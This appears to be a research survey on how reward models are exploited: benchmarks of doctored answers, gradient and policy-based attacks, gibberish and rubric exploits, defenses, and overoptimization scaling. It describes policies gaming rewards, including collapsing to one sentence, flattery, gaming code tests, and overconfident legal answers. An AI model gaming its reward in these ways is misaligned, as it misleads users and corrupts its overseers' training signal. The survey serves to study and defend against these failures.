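| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 90 | 88 | 93 | 99 | 94 |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 10 | 32 | 21 | 42 | 63 |
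| The other program pasted after the end of each | 47 | 50 | 62 | 49 | 81 |
| A well-known jailbreak prompt around a harmful request | 90 | 58 | 96 | 89 | 8 |

Contradictory comments pushed eight of the ten reward models below 50%, even though comments don't affect how a program runs. The presence of comments alone mostly doesn't explain this, since adding "# bad" to both programs had little effect on eight of the ten. Of the other two, one lost about 20 points and one gained about as much. A working program with a wrong comment is still better than a program that doesn't work, even if the comment arguably makes it worse. A policy could plausibly exploit this weakness just by praising its own code.

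The cipher is a less fair test, because a reward model that can't decode the prompt has to score the answers without the question. Some loss of accuracy is therefore reasonable. But guessing would give 50%, so GRM 8B's 28% means it systematically scored the wrong answers higher.

Larger models were not consistently more stable. Skywork-Critic did better at 70B than at 8B against misleading comments but worse against pasted code. GRM's 3B model withstood the jailbreak, but its 8B model didn't. The two 70B models, both generative, scored 89% and 8% under the same jailbreak. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

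### Adapting to a bias from a few examples

PreferenceHack, a benchmark from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), tests how quickly a reward model can learn to resist a bias its developers already know about. It covers three biases, toward length, list formatting and a positive tone, each in text and image versions. Each of the six parts has 80 examples for adapting the reward model and 920 pairs for testing it.

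GPT-4o-mini wrote the biased answers. In the length part, the prompt is a Reddit post, the right answer is a person's short summary, and the biased answer is a summary that GPT-4o-mini was instructed to make repetitive. In the format part, GPT-4o-mini rewrote a rejected chatbot answer as an unhelpful list. In the positivity part, it rewrote a good answer as flattery without useful information.

| Judge | Length | Format | Positivity |
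| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 3.9 | 48.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no examples | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, eight examples in the prompt | 8.7 | 47.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steered with up to 80 examples | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 |

Steering means recording the model's average internal activations on the examples and inserting them into selected parts of the network while the model judges new answers. The other open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, improved from 14.5% to 49.2% on length. The tests did not include any scalar reward model trained on preference data.

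The near-zero scores on length are hard to interpret because the repetitive summary may contain no errors, and some readers would probably prefer it to a terse Reddit summary. The image version is easier to interpret because the long caption is also false (for example, it may give an object the wrong color). GPT-4o chose the true caption only 22.4% of the time.

The gains from steering are also narrower than they look. The 80 examples come from the same process as the test pairs, so a model could score close to 100% on the length part just by learning to pick the shorter answer, without becoming any more resistant to other exploits.

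### Thirteen kinds of exploit in matched pairs

*HARVE* introduced RewardHackBench, a benchmark of doctored answers, in June 2026. Of its 1,203 pairs, 784 are professional pairs about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, starting from model-written drafts and existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound answer to add one specific flaw while keeping its length, structure and tone. Three law students, supervised by an attorney, reviewed every pair and rejected or revised those in which the supposedly sound answer was wrong, the flaw was too obvious, or the doctored answer had a second, unrelated error.

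On average, a doctored professional answer has 1.01 times as many words as the sound one. The lengths match less closely in tokens, the word fragments that a reward model takes as input, because legal citations take many tokens. In a sample of 19 pairs with superfluous citations, the doctored answers were about 28 tokens longer on average, and the two answers differed by more than five tokens in every pair. A reward model's low score on the citation exploits could therefore partly reflect a tendency to score longer answers higher.

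The other 419 pairs are the LLMBar pairs from the Chat Hard section of RewardBench. They test general instruction following, and developers have been able to tune their reward models on them since 2024.

*HARVE* set aside 236 of the professional pairs to develop a repair method and reports results on the remaining 967. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the sound answer higher. Both 3B models descend from Llama 3.2 3B.

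| Exploit | What the doctored answer does | Test pairs | GRM 3B | Skywork-V2 3B | Range over eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up sources | Cites court cases that don't exist | 62 | 43.5 | 85.5 | 33.9–98.4 |
| Legalese padding | Makes the same point in heavier legal jargon | 69 | 66.7 | 84.1 | 60.9–87.0 |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the point | 67 | 53.7 | 65.7 | 46.3–95.5 |
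| Missing elements | Leaves out one part of a legal test | 70 | 67.1 | 78.6 | 45.7–78.6 |
| Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 70 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.1–100.0 |
| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the argument towards what the user wants | 70 | 74.3 | 90.0 | 51.4–98.6 |
| Safety disclaimers | Gives disclaimers instead of an answer | 70 | 98.6 | 80.0 | 64.3–98.6 |
| Hedge stripping | Removes words such as "likely" and "generally" | 70 | 21.4 | 75.7 | 21.4–77.1 |
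| Neighbor drift | Answers a similar but different question | 134 | 85.8 | 79.1 | 44.8–90.3 |
| Instruction drift | Follows an altered instruction | 92 | 93.5 | 85.9 | 43.5–95.7 |
| Confident errors | States false things fluently | 47 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 61.7–80.9 |
| Subtle errors | Has a naturally occurring flaw | 100 | 88.0 | 95.0 | 88.0–95.0 |
| Crafted distractors | Is engaging but ignores the instruction | 46 | 69.6 | 82.6 | 43.5–87.0 |

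GRM 3B scores the sound answer above every answer that inverts the burden of proof and nearly every answer that uses disclaimers to evade the question. But when the flawed answer differs only in omitting the caveats, GRM 3B scores the sound answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs (21.4%). Length can't explain this, since the two answers were within five tokens of each other in 17 of 20 such pairs in the development data. A policy trained on legal questions with this reward model would probably learn to sound certain. Skywork-V2, which has the same base model and size, scores 75.7% on the same pairs, so the weakness must come largely from how the developers trained GRM.

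Other evidence suggests that reward models commonly give higher scores to answers that express certainty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to knowledge and reasoning questions. The accuracy of five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-V2 series, fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when hedged.

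The averages on RewardHackBench run from 67.5% to 84.1%. *HARVE* tested the same eight models on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, and the two columns rank them quite differently:

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardHackBench average | RM-Bench, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5 | 56.9 |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0 | 59.6 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2 | 53.0 |
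| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8 | 69.4 |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0 | 44.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1 | 54.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8 | 50.5 |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9 | 62.6 |

The hard scores differ slightly from those of Liu and colleagues, probably because *HARVE* averages over all comparisons. The 8B Skywork model ranks first on RewardHackBench but fifth on RM-Bench, where the 0.6B model scores higher. The rank correlation between the columns is only about 0.26, so the two tests don't seem to measure a single quality of "resistance to known exploits".

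Even within RewardHackBench, the average depends on the mix of pairs. On the professional pairs, InternLM2 1.8B scores about 74% and GRM 3B about 66%. On the general pairs, GRM leads by about 85% to 65%. *HARVE* points out that InternLM2 20B has a lower average than two smaller Skywork models, and adds that it does worse than them on most kinds of exploit. Its own results contradict the second part, because against each of the two the 20B model is ahead on six kinds, behind on five and level on two. It loses on the average mainly because of the two drift exploits, which account for 226 of the 967 pairs. (How much of these differences is noise, and whether they have anything to do with size, are questions for later sections.)

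### What a fixed list of exploits leaves out

These benchmarks contain only exploits that people had already thought of and, in most cases, asked a language model to write. A reward model can therefore pass all 13 tests in RewardHackBench and still have a serious flaw that a policy could find in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects more candidate flaws from recent papers, including favoring redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. Wu and colleagues expected changes tailored to a particular reward model to do more damage than their own hand-written ones. The next section covers such tailored attacks.

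Fixing a weakness that a benchmark tests for can also create one that it misses. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, correcting a single bias tends to redirect optimization towards other biases, and when developers correct for length, the most likely replacements are sycophancy and expressed confidence.

Developers can also overcorrect for length bias. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers that averaged either 171 or 477 words. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was long. An overcorrected model would score well on PreferenceHack, because the biased answer in the benchmark's length section is always the long one. It would get a low easy score on RM-Bench,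 which is a good reason to publish all three RM-Bench scores.

Fixed tests have mostly practical advantages. They take no more compute than other accuracy benchmarks (scoring every pair in RewardHackBench takes only 2,406 evaluations), and other researchers can reuse the same pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) ran reWordBench on reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 to compare training methods. *BiasReducer* (2026) reused the hard comparisons from RM-Bench and added 1,000 human judgments that don't depend on anyone inventing an exploit. In each of these, the person had preferred an answer that was shorter and had no more formatting than the other.

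A failure on a named exploit also gives developers something specific to repair. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. Although the model trained only on paraphrases, its average loss of accuracy from other kinds of changes to the Chat Hard pairs fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%. The new reward model still led to better answers than a standard one, both in best-of-64 and in fine-tuning on the selected answers, winning up to 59% of comparisons. These win rates call for some caution because Llama 3 70B both judged the comparisons and wrote the paraphrases.

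*HARVE* repairs a reward model without retraining it. It finds the directions in the model's internal representation that distinguish successful exploits from sound answers, and makes the final layer less sensitive to them. For GRM 3B, this raised accuracy on its four weakest professional exploits from 46.5% to 82.9%. A second fixed test, the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, revealed a side effect in mathematics, where accuracy fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, although it doubled to 64.3% in chat. *HARVE* did not train a policy with the repaired model, so it is unknown whether a policy would exploit it less.

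## Tests that search for a reward model's weaknesses

An adaptive test targets one particular reward model, whereas the pairs in a fixed benchmark exist before anyone picks a model to test. A search procedure edits an answer, or trains a policy to write new ones, and uses the reward model's scores to decide which changes to keep. After enough rounds, it usually finds text that this reward model overrates, even if no person would have thought of writing it.

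A high score alone doesn't show that the reward model has made a mistake, since the search may have found a good answer. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) therefore counts a failure as valid only if the answer is clearly good or clearly bad and the reward model scores it wrongly. Some tests meet the first condition by starting from an answer already known to be wrong. Others ask people or a second language model to judge the answers the search finds, and the choice of judge can change the results a great deal.

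### Editing a wrong answer until it outscores the right one

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) selects 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 on which every tested model ranks the one right answer above all three wrong ones. The search tries each kind of edit on all 300 wrong answers, and an attempt succeeds if the edited answer scores above the right one.

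Random edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided edits use the reward model's gradients to estimate which replacements would raise the score most, so the attacker needs the model's weights. Contextual edits use a separate language model to propose words that fit the surrounding text. The search scores 256 candidates at each step and keeps the best 16, for up to 512 steps, so one wrong answer can take about 131,000 evaluations.

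Another test inserts an unrelated sentence into the correct answer. The reward model fails if that answer's score rises at all, even if the ranking stays the same.

Tamber and colleagues ran all four tests on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, all built on Llama models. The RM-Bench averages come from Liu and colleagues. The other columns give attack success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets (a failed search counts as 512):

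| Size | RM-Bench average | Random edits | Gradient-guided edits | Contextual edits | Inserted sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 76.3 | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.46% |
| 3B | 81.1 | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.56% |
| 8B | 92.8 | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.01% |

Accuracy rises steadily with size, but robustness doesn't. The 3B model is the hardest to attack with all three kinds of edit, and its lead of about 27 points under random edits is far too large to be sampling error. Three models are too few to show that size is the cause. Inserted sentences rarely raise any model's score, but they do so about four times as often for the 8B model as for the other two. The difference between 1B and 3B is tiny here, and because each prompt appears with at least 100 different insertions, a few unusual prompts could account for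 much of the 8B figure.

Contextual edits have the highest success rates, but those rates are also the hardest to trust. The test assumes that an edited wrong answer is still wrong, and edits that make sense can improve it. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, the edits to a harmful answer add warnings that the material is dangerous and that nobody should share it. The original refusal is still better, but some increase in the harmful answer's score seems reasonable.

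### Small budgets make models look robust

The attack budget has a large effect on these rates. Tamber and colleagues demonstrated this on a retriever, a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. They compared an ordinary retriever with one that had trained to resist random edits:

| Search | Maximum evaluations per attempt | Ordinary retriever | Retriever trained to resist |
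| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

After training, the attack rarely succeeds with the smaller search, but it succeeds in most attempts with 16 times as many evaluations. The training did increase the number of evaluations the attack needs, but a tester who stopped at 128 steps would have badly overestimated the protection. There is no equivalent experiment on reward models, but the same thing should happen there because the search is the same.

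Very large budgets also have a drawback, because success rates no longer distinguish models once nearly every attempt succeeds. The number of steps is then more useful. Gradient-guided edits succeed against the 1B and 8B Skywork models at almost the same rate (86.3% and 88.0%), but they need 230 steps on average for the 1B model and 166 for the 8B. A shorter search would probably have made the 1B model look clearly more robust, so comparisons need equal budgets.

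### Training a policy to write overrated answers

Editing an existing answer keeps the search close to that answer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker model instead. Its method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The target's score must also exceed the average it gives to ordinary answers.

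The idea is that two reward models disagree most about strange text. In a test with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary answers (-0.05) but strongly negatively correlated with it for the attacker's answers (-0.70). So a large disagreement is a fairly good sign that an answer is bad, but a small one is little evidence of quality either way.

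An attack succeeds if the target prefers the attacker's answer to an ordinary one and an outside judge prefers the ordinary one. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, and used four human annotators and two language models as judges. For comparison, they also trained a policy on each reward model in the normal way, but for three times as many steps as gave the best results:

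| Target | Attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Prolonged normal training | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| | Prolonged normal training | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| | Prolonged normal training | 18% | 23% | 19% |

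The human judges rated only 50 samples per method, so most of their figures have a standard error of five or six points. In their ratings, the 340B model is about as vulnerable as the 70B one. With Llama 405B as the judge, the 70B model appears by far the most robust, so someone who used only this judge would have drawn the wrong conclusion about size. Llama 405B may have overrated the same answers as the 70B model, a risk that Bukharin and colleagues point out for language-model judges in general. The two models belong to the same family, which makes a shared weakness more plausible.

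Each target model also had its own weakness. The 27B model scored answers too highly when they only repeated the prompt, the 70B model when a long answer had nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model when answers had no punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transferred weakly when the Skywork model was involved and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

Some of this lack of transfer follows from the design. The attacks on the 27B and 340B models used the 70B model as the second reward model and gave the attacker a higher reward for answers that the 70B model scored low, so those attacks didn't transfer to it. For the same reason, Adv-RM can't find flaws that both reward models share, which would be the most likely to transfer.

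### A process reward model that resists one search and fails another

Tiwari and colleagues ran a gradient search on three process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The search chose up to 100 tokens to add to eight flawed solutions of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They then added the same tokens to eight solutions from AIME 2025 to see whether the effect carried over to new problems. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, without the tokens and with 100 of them:

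| Process reward model | 2024 problems, before | After | 2025 problems, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-o1, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork-o1, 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The same 100 tokens make the small Skywork model rate flawed solutions as almost certainly correct, including solutions that weren't used in the search. The 7B version's scores barely change. They rose by about 0.06 on the new problems, but adding a single optimized token had lowered them by the same amount, so with eight solutions the rise could be noise. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger models are somewhat harder to attack. That fits this pair of models, but not the Skywork-Reward-V2 models above, where the 8B version was no harder to attack than the 1B one.

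When Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on the scores from Qwen's model, the policy learned to answer every problem with one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The search did not reveal this weakness. It lowered the model's scores on the 2024 problems, which made the model look even safer.

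The two results are compatible because the token search had to leave the flawed solution in place. Qwen's model scores a solution by its worst step, so extra text can't make up for a wrong one. In training, the policy could drop the mathematics altogether. A developer who ran only the token search would have picked Qwen's model as the safest of the three.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

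Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed the need for a judge by searching only among texts that no reader would take for an answer. They trained an attacking policy with reinforcement learning and scrambled its words with a fixed substitution before the reward model scored them. The attacker received only the scores. An attack succeeds if the scrambled text scores higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

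The targets were two 8B models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the Llama version, the leader on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues tried two substitutions on each model and scored 800 texts per attack, eight for each of 100 prompts:

| Text | Llama 8B, average score | Success rate | Qwen3 8B, average score | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
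| Random tokens | -3.4 | 0% | -7.9 | 1.0% |
| Attack across two vocabularies | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Attack with shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Random tokens get low scores, so these reward models don't overrate everything unfamiliar. Only particular patterns score high, and the attacker needed training to find them. Before the attacker was trained, the Llama model scored only 1.1% of texts with the shuffled vocabulary above GPT-5's answers.

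The patterns can also be fragile. Zhang and colleagues shortened the texts from the attack across two vocabularies on the Llama model. Texts cut to 1,792 tokens scored only about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048-token texts averaged more than 30.

### Rewards made of written criteria

Some developers replace the reward model's single number with a rubric, a list of written criteria that are each worth some number of points. One language model writes the rubric for each task, and another applies it. A rubric might seem harder to exploit because anyone can read its criteria.

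*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested rubrics on 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence contains no prevention trials. One criterion in a generated rubric gave full marks for "0.0%". The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no such figure scored 36.

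The attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checks the attacker's answer against a list of claims that an honest answer may and may not make. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer breaks these rules and scores at least as high as the honest one.

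Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. The exploitation rate was 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5, 10% or 11% for the three GPT-5.6 models, 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. Qin and colleagues don't consider differences between models with neighboring rates reliable. On 45 tasks that they selected for difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric whose only criteria were decisiveness and good citations was exploited on 64% of these tasks, and rubrics by seven of the eleven models were exploited at least as often. Detailed criteria may help the attacker because they specify which false claim earns points.

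For rubrics by Opus 5, replacing the attacker with GPT-5.5 made little difference, changing the exploitation count from 12 to 10 of the 150 tasks. The choice of checker matters far more. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacks on them and all the grades fixed, and changed only the checker. The exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. It isn't clear which checker is right, so the ranking of rubric writers is more trustworthy than the absolute rates, though it has been tested with only one checker.

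Chance also affects whether a rubric gets exploited. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, the attacker exploited some rubrics but not others on 27 of the tasks.

### Defenses that don't carry over

Adversarial training adds the results of an attack to a reward model's training data, so the model learns to score them lower. It can also help test whether robustness is a single quantity. If it were, training against one attack should help about equally against the others.

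Tamber and colleagues trained several versions of a 3B reward model, each against a different kind of change, and attacked them all in the same way. These are the success rates after training of medium strength:

| Trained against | Random edits | Gradient-guided edits | Contextual edits | Inserted sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
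| Gradient-guided edits | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Small shifts in the tokens' numerical representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| All of these except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against random edits helps much more against random edits than against gradient-guided ones. Training against inserted sentences nearly eliminates the model's weakness to them but leaves it open to most edits. Training on paraphrases, which helped Wu and colleagues against many harmless rewordings, does almost nothing here. None of these methods protects much against contextual edits, although all of them make the search take more steps.

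Stronger training widens the differences between attacks. Random edits succeeded 29.7% of the time against the version trained most strongly to resist them, while gradient-guided edits succeeded 70.0% of the time and contextual edits 95.0%. The same model could therefore look fairly robust or almost defenseless, depending on the attack. A defense can also worsen another weakness. Training on shifted representations, at its low and high settings, raised the failure rate for inserted sentences from 2.3% to about 4%.

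Ordinary benchmark accuracy doesn't reflect any of this. On RewardBench 2, the 3B versions all scored between 64.3 and 67.3. The version trained most strongly against random edits scored 65.7, almost the same as the untreated model's 65.3.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their attacker's answers to the training data as rejected answers, trained a new reward model, and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. This suggests that the reward model had become robust to Adv-RM, but the edit results are a good reason not to claim broader robustness. Adding more than about 1,000 answers made the resulting policies worse, probably because the attacker's answers are so alike that the reward model overfits to them.

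Protection against one weakness carries over to similar ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied flattery, excessive length and code that games its tests. A defense trained only on flattery shortened answers from 347 to 178 tokens, close to the 165 tokens achieved by training on all three. The same defense reduced gaming of code tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while training on all three reduced it to 21.4%. Exploits spread more readily than protection does. A policy trained only on gaming code tests also became more flattering, with its flattery rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%.

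### Whether ordinary training finds the same flaws

One can object that searches like these find weaknesses a policy wouldn't exploit during training, because it starts out writing fluent text and a KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. No developer would release a policy that answers in scrambled tokens, either.

For gibberish, the objection looks right. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, and a rough calculation suggests how much that matters. The best attack on the Llama model beat GPT-5's answers by about 26 points. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a text of 2,048 tokens, the penalty cancels this advantage if

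$$0.01 \times 2{,}048 \times c > 26, \qquad \text{so } c > 1.3,$$

where $c$ is the average penalty per token in nats, before multiplying by $\beta$. If the policy learned to write one such text with near certainty, $c$ would exceed 1.3 whenever the original policy gave its tokens a typical probability below about 28%. Gibberish should normally be much less likely than that, although repeated fragments become easier to predict. The policy would also have to come across such text in the first place.

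In an experiment with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues continued normal training far past the best point. Only 1.3% of the answers met their strict criterion for a successful attack, which required a gold score in roughly the bottom few percent. Many of the others were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Selecting from a few answers may be safer still. Qin and colleagues had an ordinary policy write five answers to each of 18 hard tasks and used the rubric to select one. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the selected answer was never dishonest.

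But the policy trained on Qwen's process reward model collapsed without an attacker, and it settled on a short, natural sentence rather than gibberish. A KL penalty would probably not have prevented this, because the penalty on such a sentence is small. Even if the original policy had only a one-in-a-billion chance of giving that answer, the penalty at $\beta = 0.01$ would be about 0.2. That would reduce the answer's score from 1.0 to about 0.8, still above the 0.66 average for flawed solutions. In the study by Bukharin and colleagues, human judges also marked 18% to 24% of answers from prolonged normal training as successful attacks on the three large reward models.

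A search can exploit a reward model even when nobody intends it to. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, in which researchers used a reward model to identify those answers. The search came to favor prompts that led to safe answers the reward model misclassified as unsafe.

The best evidence that artificial attacks matter comes from repairing the flaws they reveal and then training policies normally. When Bukharin and colleagues did this, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model, though their best performance was only slightly better. Finding the flaws and retraining took about three times as much computation as standard RLHF. Tamber and colleagues compared two 8B reward models, one of which had strong training against edits and inserted sentences. Both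 scored 70.3 on RewardBench 2, but the hardened model produced a modestly better policy. With $\beta = 0.02$, a language-model judge preferred that policy in 45.8% of comparisons and the other in 38.9%.

A search can also stay closer to what policies write. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* searches for overrated answers among the likely continuations of a policy trained to prefer bad answers, so the text stays coherent. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for habits that can be described in words instead of complete answers. From 50 pairs scored by the 7B model RM-Mistral, it identified six habits, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built around such habits improved the RewardHackBench results of all three reward models tested. A policy could pick up any of these habits without moving far from ordinary text, so a KL penalty would do little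 to prevent them.

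## Experiments that optimize against reward models of different sizes

Searching for text that a reward model overrates can show that the model has weaknesses, but not how much optimization a developer can apply before those weaknesses outweigh the benefits. Measuring this directly would require people to grade a policy's answers at many points in training, for every reward model compared. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a large reward model's scores in place of human grades. Researchers still use versions of their method to compare reward models of different sizes.

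### A large reward model in place of human judges

Researchers use a large reward model, called the gold reward model, to score pairs of answers and label the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They train smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels instead of human ones. They then optimize a policy against a single proxy and track the policy's proxy and gold scores to see when overoptimization begins.

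Gao and colleagues used the 6B reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model. The proxies had 3M to 3B parameters and were trained on 90,000 labeled pairs, and the policy usually had 1.2B parameters. All of these models descended from GPT-3. To make scores comparable, they shifted them so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. Most of their PPO runs had no KL penalty, because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

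One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12M proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90, but its gold score was -0.34.

### Finding the peak of the curve

Results for a single prompt jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score $R$:

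$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the optimization method. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly further optimization worsens them.

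The researchers chose the formulas by trying several, which would normally be a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

The gold score for best-of-n peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. This happens at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) If $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.80 when $d = 2$. That distance is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n = 147 by the usual formula.

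The next table compares this invented proxy with another one that has the same $\alpha$ but a $\beta$ of 0.15:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.20 | Gold score, β = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| 3,331 | 7.11 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.53 | 1.03 |

Reducing $\beta$ by a quarter raises the peak by a third and moves it from about 150 samples to about 3,300. Someone who tested only best-of-4 would see almost no difference between the two proxies.

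For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. The gold score then declines more gradually than with best-of-n, returning to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak rather than four times.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the proxy score would then be a gain in the gold score, however far optimization went. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse on the unusual answers that heavy optimization produces. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to errors of this kind, so they interpret a lower $\beta$ as greater robustness.

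### Larger proxies and more training data

In the paper's experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, so larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every size, so the whole benefit of a larger proxy appeared in $\beta$. The fitted coefficients imply that larger proxies peak later, although one sentence in the paper's discussion of policy size could be read as saying that they peak earlier.

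More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, although the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same data again didn't help. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 (guessing gives 0.693). Larger models did not need fewer comparisons to start learning something useful, and Gao and colleagues warn that this result conflicts with some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

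Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with public models and made it more realistic by reversing 25% of the gold labels, since human annotators often disagree. Their proxies had 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters, and the gold model had 7B. They also tested ensembles of five proxies that differed only in their random seed. An ensemble's score can be the lowest of the five scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With 44M proxies and noisy labels, these ensembles scored about 75% higher than a single proxy at best-of-12,500 and didn't overoptimize. In PPO, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization with an ensemble, while a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles helped at all three sizes, so a developer can use an ensemble and larger reward models together.

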